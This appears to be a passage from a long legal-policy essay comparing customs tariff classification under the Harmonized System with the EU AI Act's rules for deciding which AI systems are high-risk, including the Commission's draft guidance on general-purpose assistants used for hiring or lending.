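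A judgment about tomatoes stays useful because tomatoes change little, but a smartwatch has usually left the shops long before seven years are up, so a judgment about it matters mainly for its reasoning. In the Ford case, for example, the court's reading of "principally designed for" applies to later vehicles too, although customs officers still have to examine each new model's seats and floor.

### Rewriting the list

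The HS took effect in 1988. The first revision followed in 1996, and later ones in 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The next edition takes effect on January 1, 2028. The World Customs Organization normally reviews the list over five years, but it extended the latest review to six because the pandemic had delayed discussions, according to its *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*.

That review ran from July 2019 to June 2025. The Harmonized System Committee provisionally adopted the full package in March 2025, and the WCO's governing council then recommended it to member governments, which had six months to object. The WCO announced in January 2026 that the governments had accepted it. They now have about two years to revise their tariffs and software. A change proposed at the start of the review will have taken eight and a half years to reach the tariff, and one agreed in the last few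 months will have taken more than two and a half. A product that appeared after June 2025 will probably have to wait until about 2033 for a change, if the WCO returns to its five-year schedule.

Faster revision would also make more work for importers, who have to check their codes after every new edition. One shortcut practitioners described to Grainger was reusing the code from the previous shipment, which will be wrong if the code has changed.

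The 2028 edition of the Harmonized System adds six headings and 428 subheadings and drops five headings and 172 subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization. One new heading covers dietary supplements, which customs officials have long had trouble placing between food and medicine. Supplements are not new, so the delay in giving them a heading had little to do with the pace of technology. Some requests for new entries don't begin with a classification dispute. Freight News reports that a WTO committee asked the Harmonized System Committee to create categories for menstrual products after a session on how to support trade in them.

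### Smartphones, drones and 3D printers

All three products got their first specific entries in the 2022 edition. The length of the delay depends on which date counts as the product's arrival, so the table gives both an early commercial model and a later one that reached many more buyers.

| Product | Early model | Influential later model | First entry of its own | Delay from each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
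| Smartphone | IBM Simon, 1994 | Apple iPhone, 2007 | Subheading 8517.13, 2022 | 28 and 15 years |
| Camera drone | Parrot AR.Drone, 2010 | DJI Phantom, 2013 | Heading 8806, 2022 | 12 and 9 years |
| 3D printer | 3D Systems SLA-1, about 1988 | MakerBot Cupcake, 2009 | Heading 8485, 2022 | About 34 and 13 years |

The revision calendar explains most of the delay for drones. If the 2017 edition closed to new proposals as far in advance as the 2028 edition did, it closed in mid-2014, about a year after the Phantom drone went on sale. The calendar cannot explain the delay for smartphones, because on the same assumption the iPhone had been on sale for about two years when the 2012 edition closed.

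Smartphones probably took longer to get their own subheading because they already fit tolerably well among telephones. The new subheading and its legal note "clarify and confirm" the heading customs officers were already using, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments to the HS Nomenclature*. This should largely end the argument over whether a smartphone is a telephone, a computer or a camera. But it did not help classify smartwatches, which contain much of the same hardware and still have no entry of their own.

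Drones had no settled classification. In one ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified a video drone with cameras, in subheading 8525.80, reasoning that its main purpose was to take pictures and so the camera gave it its essential character. In *Internal Advice request regarding the tariff classification* (2022), the agency's headquarters classified four other models as aircraft under GRI 1, in subheadings that also cover full-sized helicopters and airplanes. Three of the models had plastic bodies and resembled helicopters, and the fourth was made of Styrofoam and resembled an airplane.

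That ruling is dated January 11, 2022, and the new heading for drones took effect in the United States later that month. The agency may have taken about seven years to decide the question. The ruling's file number, H260564, is about 500 higher than that of the Apple Watch ruling, H260060, which Apple requested in December 2014. If the agency numbers its files in order of arrival, the drone question reached headquarters around the beginning of 2015.

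The new heading settled whether a drone is a camera or an aircraft, but officers now have to choose between its subheadings. In December 2025, HMRC ruled on two camera drones three days apart. Both were foldable, had four motors and weighed less than 249 grams. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014485* (2025) placed one in subheading 8806.21, which is for light drones that fly only by remote control. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600014490* (2025) placed the other in 8806.91, which is for other light drones. The two products may have differed in whether they could fly a route on their own. An importer of a similar drone would still need to find out how much automatic flight moves a product from one subheading to the other.

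Old classifications also remain in software. After the 2022 edition took effect, Grainger asked two online tools to classify a "drone". An experimental WCO tool, trained on past customs declarations, gave the camera heading as its most likely answer. A Nigerian government tool gave a 99.65 percent chance that it was a helicopter.

Before 2022, customs officers typically classified a 3D printer by the material it worked with, so a plastic-extruding model went with other machinery for plastics. The new heading 8485 groups these machines, but Thomson Reuters shows that its subheadings separate them by material: metal; plastics or rubber; and plaster, cement, ceramics or glass. A machine that can print in both metal and plastic now has a clear heading, but officers may still need GRI 3 to choose its subheading.

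A new heading can also change where existing products belong. The 2022 edition added heading 8524 for flat-panel display modules, so a replacement phone screen may belong there rather than with telephone parts.

### How often trained classifiers disagree

The Canadian auditors' estimate of misclassified imports measures error, not how often two competent people would choose different codes. American enforcement figures are even less specific. U.S. Customs and Border Protection completed 465 audits in fiscal year 2025 and collected $235.5 million from them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but these audits covered more than classification.

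Grainger's study helps explain where errors come from. He interviewed nine senior people in companies, governments and international organizations, and drew on classroom discussions with customs managers and small business owners. They described copying the supplier's code, searching on Google and accepting whatever the software suggested. A supplier's code may be right for the exporting country but wrong for the importing one, because countries add their own digits. Nine interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The study's sponsor, Avalara, also sells classification software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But the participants had little reason to invent habits that make their profession look careless.

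Tests of AI on tariff codes provide more direct evidence about human experts, because the researchers first had to establish the correct answers. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses 632 products from a large online marketplace. Two experts assigned ten-digit codes, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team dropped a product if neither expert's code was valid. Another senior expert then recoded a random tenth of the products and disagreed with 2 percent of the answers. The researchers put human experts' accuracy at 95 percent, while the best AI system they tested scored 46.8 percent.

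The 2 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it represents roughly one disagreement among about 63 products, a tenth of the 632. It also compares the last expert's answers with the agreed answers, not the first two experts' answers with each other. Dropping products with no valid code probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

A later study of the same products found much more doubt. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built an AI system whose six-digit codes differed from the published answers for 226 of the 632 products. A second AI model checked each mismatch against the official rules, and an expert trained in customs classification confirmed or overrode its judgment.

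| Expert's judgment | Products | Share of all 632 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's code had better support | 96 | 15% |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | 13% |
| The published code had better support | 34 | 5% |
| The product description or published code was faulty | 13 | 2% |

One borderline product, the control board of a washing machine, could be classified with washing machine parts or with electrical control panels, and there are precedents for both. The expert noted that national practice varies for some clothing.

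The 13 percent is based on one person's judgment, after reading an AI model's opinion, of what other professionals might think, so it is not a measured rate of disagreement. It may be too low, because the audit left out products on which the system and the published answers agreed, some of which may also be borderline. It may also be too high, because the researchers were auditing their own system's apparent mistakes and had an interest in finding fault with the published answers. They call the results preliminary. They say that accepting the first and last groups in the table as correct would raise the system's score from 64.2 to 85.8 percent, but their counts give about 81 percent.

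Even so, the two studies are hard to reconcile. If the audit is right about the 96 products, the original experts chose the less well-supported code for 15 percent of the list, yet a colleague who checked a sample agreed with nearly all of their choices. People with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case a high rate of agreement does not show that they are applying the rules correctly. The original experts and the auditors may also have followed different national practices, since the benchmark used American codes and the audit team included Chinese customs officials.

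### Can rulings make up for unclear categories?

One defense of the system is that categories can be vague as long as customs authorities issue enough rulings. Kaplow's view that a predictable standard works much like a rule supports this defense. BTI decisions last three years, so the EU can have up to 135,000 in force at once, or more than 20 for every six-digit HS subheading. Rulings are also fairly cheap. U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimates that each request takes its staff 46 hours and that all requests together cost the government about $15.4 million a year.

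But a large database may not cover the product an importer needs to classify. The experts who worked with Yang and colleagues were classifying ordinary products from an online marketplace. They searched CROSS for rulings on similar goods before applying the tariff rules themselves, and very rarely found any. The gap is likely to be worse for new inventions, because the first importers have few precedents when the classification is most uncertain. Rulings can also contradict each other, as HMRC's did on smartwatches.

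Another objection is that the system favors large importers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimates that an applicant spends 20 hours on a ruling request, at a lawyer's rate of $109.23 an hour, or about $2,185 in total. That cost is the same however much the applicant imports. When Fitbit's trackers moved to a different heading, the duty fell by 1.7 percentage points. At that difference, a ruling pays for itself only after about $128,500 of imports. A shop that imports $20,000 of goods would save $340 in duty.

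The agency states that the process has no impact on small businesses. This may be true in that nobody has to request a ruling, but an importer who can't afford to ask still risks choosing the wrong code. Grainger reports that fear of fines and the technical language of the HS can put inexperienced businesses off foreign trade altogether.

Small importers benefit somewhat from rulings that larger companies have paid for, because the databases are open to everyone. The system also seems to favor companies that import a lot of one product, as Apple does, more than large companies in general, because a retailer with 100,000 products would need two million hours to request a ruling on each. According to Grainger, such retailers check their most important products closely, use software for many of the others and may accept some risk of error.

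Organized industries have a further advantage when a dispute reaches the Harmonized System Committee. The European Commission consults European trade associations, among others, when it needs outside advice on the EU's position. A small importer with no association to represent it may learn of the committee's decision only when customs revokes its ruling.

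## How does the EU AI Act decide which systems are high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, providers classify their own systems before putting them on the market, and an authority may check the result later. An importer who is unsure how to classify a product, by contrast, can ask customs for a binding answer. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* gives providers a checklist of six questions. Is the product an AI system? What is its intended purpose? Is it part of a regulated product? Does its use appear in Annex III? If so, does the Article 6(3) filter exempt it? Does a transitional rule apply? The routes through regulated products and Annex III are separate, and a system can be high-risk under both.

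### The system and its purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software based on machine learning generally meets this definition, but a payroll program that only follows rules written by its programmers does not. The boundary is less clear for simple statistical tools. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyze patterns, but *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) points out that the guidelines do not define the phrase.

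The provider then has to establish the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

This wording closely follows medical device law. The EU's 1993 medical devices directive defined a device's intended purpose by the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional materials. The European Court of Justice applied that directive to software in *Snitem* (2017), a case about a Philips program that helped hospital doctors prescribe drugs. France required a national certificate for such programs. Philips and a trade association, Snitem, objected that the program already carried the CE mark, which shows that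 a product meets EU rules.

The Court held that a program is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect problems such as drug interactions and excessive doses, even if the program does not act on the body. But it is a medical device only for that function, so modules without a medical purpose, such as those that only store records, did not need the CE mark. A multi-function product could therefore fall partly within a legal category, which is impossible in the HS. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter about AI components that work together.

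Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, although the Commission's draft takes foreseeable uses into account when a provider markets a system for almost anything. The provider of a high-risk system must also manage the risks from foreseeable misuse.

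Some of the Act's rules go beyond intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, bans the sale of systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers any system whose design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. Annex III has no general test of that kind.

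### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the roughly 20 EU product laws in Annex I, which cover goods such as toys, elevators and medical devices. Second, the product must require a conformity assessment by an independent body before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

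The European Parliament and Council rewrote the definition of "safety component" in the 2026 regulation because the term had caused trouble. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control, but the next paragraph still covers such a system if its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI feature that adjusts an elevator's speed to save electricity would therefore still be a safety component if a malfunction could injure passengers, even if the provider describes it only as an energy-saving feature.

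The regulation narrowed Article 6(1) in two other ways. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs an independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of the radio spectrum. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

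### The eight areas of Annex III

Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses by area, such as education or employment, but most software used in those two areas is not on the list. The table gives one listed use from each area.

| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognizing people's emotions |
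| Critical infrastructure | Acting as a safety component in the water supply |
| Education and training | Evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment | Recruiting or selecting workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
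| Justice and democratic processes | Influencing the outcome of an election |

A use on the list can still be unlawful. Emotion recognition, for instance, is generally banned in workplaces and schools, so the high-risk rules apply to it only where the Act still allows it.

A system can be high-risk even if the listed use is not its main use. For example, the European Commission states in its draft that systems that evaluate people are covered whether evaluation is their only purpose or one of several. Having a human make the decision does not change the classification either, because the software's purpose stays the same. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to avoid the classification.

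However, classification can depend on who uses the system. An accounting firm, for example, might use AI to meet its legal duty to check for money laundering. In the Commission's view, the firm is acting on its own behalf, so its software is not a law enforcement system. The same software would be more likely to fall on the high-risk list if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

The Commission's treatment of credit scores is harder to follow. Annex III covers software that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings, not legal entities), so software that rates only companies is outside it. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons even in their business activity. Yet in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. A provider that lends to self-employed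 plumbers could therefore find support in the draft for placing its system either inside or outside Annex III.

### The filter

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if the provider shows that it meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| The system is intended to... | Example that may qualify | Example that would not |
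|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as more or less useful to the official |
| Improve the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detect patterns in decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
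| Prepare for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The third condition allows the software a larger role than the other conditions do. The software can prompt officials to reconsider a decision, but only after they have completed their own assessment, and a person must properly review the case before anything changes.

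The European Commission's *Article 6* justifies the exception on the ground that some systems pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. It is less clear whether a provider must prove this separately. Under the Commission's draft, it need not, since meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains. But the draft also says that providers should read the conditions narrowly, in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome. A form of the general test therefore still applies when providers interpret the specific conditions.

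A listed system that poses almost no risk is still classified as high-risk if it meets none of the exception's four conditions. In Schauer's terms, the exception makes the list less overinclusive but replaces one generalization with four smaller ones.

Providers cannot use the filter for systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behavior. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. But ranking job applicants by their likely performance almost certainly is, so the filter offers little to providers of the hiring tools most people would think of first.

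The person profiled does not have to be the one affected by the decision. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. Such a tool might meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and remains high-risk.

### Tests for a minor function

Several of the Act's exceptions depend on a function being minor, but they measure this in different ways. Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorization system as one that assigns people to categories using their biometric data. It excludes a system that is "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A likely example is a shopping app that analyzes a customer's face to show how glasses would look. This test resembles the principal function test in customs law because it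 compares the biometric feature with the service around it.

The filter instead depends on how a task relates to the decision it serves. A program that only finds and marks exact duplicates in visa files can qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, even though that task is the whole product. Under Annex III, ranking applicants does not become a narrow procedural task because it takes up only 1 percent of an assistant's operating time, though a provider that has read customs rulings might expect the small share to help.

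Because the new rule on safety components uses the word "solely", a system with even one safety-related use loses that rule's exclusion, even if most of its work concerns convenience. This test differs from others in the Act, so lawyers cannot take the idea of a minor function from one part and apply it throughout.

### Who checks the provider's answer

A provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to national authorities on request. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept the registration duty but no longer required providers to enter a summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where they offer the system. The public can still see which condition a provider claims, but usually won't see the reasoning behind the claim.

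Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority, the body that checks products already on sale, overturn the provider's conclusion. If the authority has sufficient reason to think a system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. It can then order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. A provider faces a fine if it fails to comply or if it misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

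For many general-purpose assistants, the authority will be the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under the 2026 regulation, it alone supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. A national authority that suspects one of these providers of an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Commission will therefore both write the guidelines on Article 6 and enforce the article against the largest AI developers, subject to review by the Court of Justice.

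The duties to document and register apply to a provider that accepts that its system is listed in Annex III but claims an exception, whereas a provider that concludes its system was never listed does not have to file anything under Article 6. The authorities can still investigate such a system, but no database entry will alert them to it. In a doubtful case, a provider may find it easier to describe the intended purpose narrowly than to claim an exception.

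### The rules that do not apply yet

The high-risk duties in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The 2026 regulation postponed the Annex III duties to December 2, 2027 and the product duties to August 2, 2028. One reason was the lack of technical standards for compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

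Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has sold one unit of a model before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. The exemption will be easier to apply to a machine built in identical copies than to an online assistant updated every few weeks, because someone will have to decide which update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

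The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 6, with practical examples, by February 2, 2026. The Commission published a draft on May 19 and took comments until June 23, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's checklist still referred to the draft in September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

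The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But Article 80 requires the authorities to take them into account, so providers will have good reason to follow them. The EU's explanatory notes on monitors and set-top boxes had a similar status, and customs officers relied on them. The draft guidelines are also far longer than the rules they explain, with nearly 150 pages on Annex III alone.

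The 2026 regulation also introduced a list of codes for AI systems. Governments use the codes to identify which kinds of system an independent testing body is competent to assess. The list resembles the beginning of a tariff schedule, but a system's code has no effect on whether it is high-risk. One code covers systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI." Many AI agents run on general-purpose models, so they fit the first code and are also named in the second. The overlap may do little harm, since the European Parliament and Council designed the list so that codes from different groups can be combined.

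### A closed list and how to change it

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers criticizes the Act for sorting systems into closed categories fixed in advance. He argues, as other legal scholars have, that a law truly based on risk would require a closer look at the risk of each system. This is Schauer's point about rules, applied to the Act. The filter answers only part of the objection, because it exempts some harmless systems but does not add dangerous ones whose use is not listed.

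The European Commission defends the list in its draft as a way to concentrate the burden on a limited set of uses and spare most systems in the eight areas. A list is also more practical, because if every provider had to assess its system's overall risk, the first estimate would come from the company with the most to gain from a low one. A provider can slant its answer about a listed use too, but an authority can more easily check whether a product ranks job applicants than whether its overall risk is acceptable.

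The Commission can also change the list without a new act of Parliament, and Article 112 requires it to review the list every year. Under Article 7, it can add a use by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Even with the time needed to gather evidence and draft the change, this should be much faster than the five- or six-year revisions of the HS.

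However, the Commission can't add a ninth area on its own. This makes the areas the slowest part of the list to change, although they are also the part most likely to exclude an unforeseen danger. If AI companions turned out to harm many lonely people by making them dependent, and the companions fit none of the eight areas, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the Act, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. Article 112 provides for a review of the areas by August 2028 and every four years after that.

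The Commission has similar powers over the filter. It may add or modify conditions to exempt more systems if there is concrete and reliable evidence that those systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that the condition is weakening protection.

### Help before launch

A provider in doubt can ask the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority, as the Commission recommends in its draft. Unlike a customs ruling, the reply is not binding under the Act, so the authority that later examines the system may still disagree with it.

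A provider can also apply to join a regulatory sandbox, where it can develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have access to at least one sandbox by August 2, 2027, a year later than first planned and four months before the Annex III duties begin. The AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. A sandbox gives a provider much more contact with the authorities than a ruling request gives an importer, but joining one would be a lot of work just to answer a simple question about classification.

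### How well people classify

In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the Act. It judged 18 percent to be high-risk and 42 percent low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40 percent. The sample was not random, and the final text replaced those drafts in 2024, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many systems are unclear today. They do show that classification was already uncertain before legislators finished the list.

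Schnitzer and colleagues studied people working with the final text. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's tests, with definitions and examples, and tried it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 of them classify AI systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

In the observed sessions, people struggled with the definition of an AI system and with "safety component," which means something different in the EU's machinery rules. They were less confident when a system had many functions or was still in development than when it had a clear purpose. Some made mistakes on the questions about banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system rather than what it was for. Afterward, only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without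 help.

Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about other EU product laws and independent assessments, which requires knowledge of those laws as well as the AI Act. Only six opened the contact details for an expert, although participants rated access to an expert very highly. The researchers suggest that most people do not need an expert but that the rest need one badly.

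The researchers did not report how many final classifications were correct, so these figures do not measure accuracy. The share who had trouble may also understate the problem, since someone who misreads "safety component" without noticing would not report difficulty. However, people may have less trouble now, because the participants did this work before the Commission published its examples, and examples were among the most popular forms of help in the tool. A study like the ones on tariff codes would need agreed answers to compare with people's choices. Nobody has these yet for the harder systems, because the high-risk duties have not begun and the courts have not interpreted Article 6.

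## Is a general-purpose assistant high-risk if it could be used for hiring or lending?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant that could be used for hiring or lending is usually high-risk, unless its provider rules out those uses in everything it publishes about the product. The text of the AI Act is less clear. Hiring and lending are good test cases because nobody disputes that the core uses of AI in both are high-risk. The Commission's standard examples include résumé-sorting software and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. A general-purpose assistant can do both without modification, even if its provider designed it for neither.

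Many tasks close to a hiring decision aren't high-risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines, gives the example of a system that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's specifications, which the Article 6(3) filter exempts. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says that planning interviews and spotting duplicate applications can also stay outside the high-risk category, while scoring, filtering or ranking candidates will typically fall inside it. In lending, Annex III covers judging a person's ability and willingness to pay, or turning that judgment into a score. It exempts fraud detection, but the Commission would apply the exemption only to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, so a general-purpose assistant would be unlikely to qualify.

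### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it classified systems by their intended purpose and made no special provision for systems that could be used for almost anything. Under the Council's draft of November 2021, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who then gave it a regulated purpose would count as its provider.

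A year later the Council changed its mind. Under the position it adopted on December 6, 2022, a general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider could avoid the requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position, too late to have much influence on the text.

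Neither version survived the negotiations with Parliament. The final Act, published in July 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the European Parliament says regulates them by their capabilities. Systems built on those models stayed under Article 6 with all other AI systems, and the Act has no special rule for when they are high-risk. The Commission knew that this left a question open, and its consultation questionnaire in the summer of 2025 had a heading on how intended purpose applies to general-purpose systems (see the response from the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, 2025).

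### Paragraph 12

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, a general-purpose assistant would be high-risk if its provider offers it for almost any setting or task and neither restricts it consistently nor rules out high-risk uses. Its intended purpose "will be deemed" to include those uses. To decide whether this applies, an authority would read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales materials and technical documentation together.

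The European Commission adds that this will happen "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. A ban in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or positioning effectively promote the banned use. Limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

DLA Piper calls this, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The wording of paragraph 12 may be stricter. A provider can normally rebut a presumption with evidence, for example that it has no customers in recruitment. Paragraph 12 contains no such defense, so the provider's only remedy is to change its documents. DLA Piper also writes that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which defines the purpose by the provider's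 information. A user's choices matter under a different article, which covers parties that repurpose a system.

In a statement of July 20, 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected that paragraph 12 makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. Providers can foresee that some customers will use a capable assistant to rank job applicants. If that were enough to make the use an intended one, almost no use would count as foreseeable misuse.

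The Commission treats hiring as outside a product's intended purpose if the provider consistently excludes it, however foreseeable that use is. A customer who ranks applicants anyway is misusing the product. If the provider's documents neither invite nor forbid a foreseeable use, the Commission treats that use as intended.

The Act's support for this step is doubtful. In the Commission's favor, "any task" literally includes ranking job applicants, and a company that sells its assistant in those words chose them to win customers. The 2024 text of Article 75 also refers to general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, and provides for authorities to check whether those systems comply with the Act. Legislators apparently thought some such systems might have high-risk duties.

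Article 3(12) weighs against the Commission's view because it refers to a use "specified" by the provider, including its specific context and conditions, and a slogan saying that a system can help with any task specifies very little. Parliament and the Council also chose to put a foreseeability test in the 2026 ban on systems that make intimate images, but not in Annex III. The drafting history also weighs against the Commission's view, because the Council's 2022 text covered any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose, and the final Act does not. Paragraph 12 comes close to restoring that rule through guidelines. Its reading is well supported where a provider's marketing invites hiring uses, but much less so where the provider has not mentioned them.

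### One assistant, three sets of documents

In this example, a company sells businesses an assistant with the slogan "help with any task at work." It can read documents, compare them and produce ranked lists. The software is essentially the same in each row of the table, except for the refusals in the last row.

| What the provider's documents contain | Result under paragraph 12 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
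| The slogan, and nothing about hiring | High-risk | Whether a slogan "specifies" hiring as a use |
| The slogan, and a ban on hiring uses in the terms of service only | High-risk if the marketing promotes such uses, and probably high-risk even if it does not | Whether a specific ban outweighs a general slogan |
| A ban on hiring uses in all materials, and software that declines to score or rank applicants | Not high-risk because of hiring | Whether other listed uses are still open |

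If the documents are silent, the assistant would be high-risk even when a restaurant used it only to translate menus, because the classification applies to the system and not to each customer's use of it. The provider couldn't rely on the filter, since ranking applicants almost always involves profiling them. Because paragraph 12 refers to high-risk uses in general, the provider would presumably also have to show that the assistant was fit to mark exams and assess borrowers. It is hard to see how a provider could adequately test the accuracy of a product with no specific task.

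If the terms of service forbid hiring uses but the website shows a recruiter asking the assistant for the best five of 200 applicants, the assistant is high-risk. It would be high-risk even without paragraph 12, because under Article 3(12) sales materials are evidence of purpose. Ford's brochures similarly weakened its case about the vans.

The answer is less certain if the website never mentions recruitment. The Commission's warning against relying on a ban alone applies only where the provider's presentation promotes the banned use or provides for it. But the Commission also wants limits to appear in all the materials, and advertising the assistant for "any task" without qualification is inconsistent with a ban. Freshfields omits the condition about the provider's presentation and tells its readers that asserting an exclusion in the terms is insufficient. A cautious provider would read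 the Commission's paragraph the same way, although a court might well give more weight to a specific ban than to a vague slogan.

The assistant whose materials all ban hiring uses is the easiest to defend. The Commission asks providers to describe their limits, not to enforce them technically, so the assistant's refusals matter mainly as evidence that the provider is serious about the ban. Some employers will get around the refusals, perhaps by asking for a ranking of anonymous "profiles," and that would be foreseeable misuse. But if the same materials don't also exclude lending, the assistant is still high-risk, because a bank could use it to judge borrowers. To avoid this, the provider would have to exclude every use listed in Annex III that the assistant can perform, and it would probably have to change its slogan as well.

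### What large providers' policies permit

Large providers have tended to allow hiring and lending uses with conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and credit, without human review. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment and finance if no human supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treats hiring tools and judgments of creditworthiness as high-risk uses, and in consumer-facing products it requires a qualified professional to review the output.

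These policies leave the providers in a weak position under paragraph 12. An employer could satisfy OpenAI's condition by having a manager check the assistant's ranking of applicants. But the Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a policy of this kind does not exclude the uses that Annex III covers. OpenAI's policy also names employment as an area where customers may use the product with precautions. Unless the companies' other documents are much stricter, their assistants would probably be high-risk. The marketing makes this more likely, since DLA Piper reports that many providers explicitly mention human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions when they promote their products.

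The providers could fairly reply that they can set a condition on a use without inviting it. A rule that a person must review each decision gives job applicants some protection. If the rule counts as proof that the provider intended hiring uses, the provider has a reason to replace it with a flat ban, which costs far less than Ford's disposable seats. Applicants would be no better off if employers ignored the ban and nobody enforced it. Paragraph 12 guards against this only if an authority can tell that a ban is for show, which requires evidence of how customers actually use the product.

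Companies revise these policies often, and they have until December 2, 2027, when the Annex III duties begin, to do so again.

### When the customer becomes the provider

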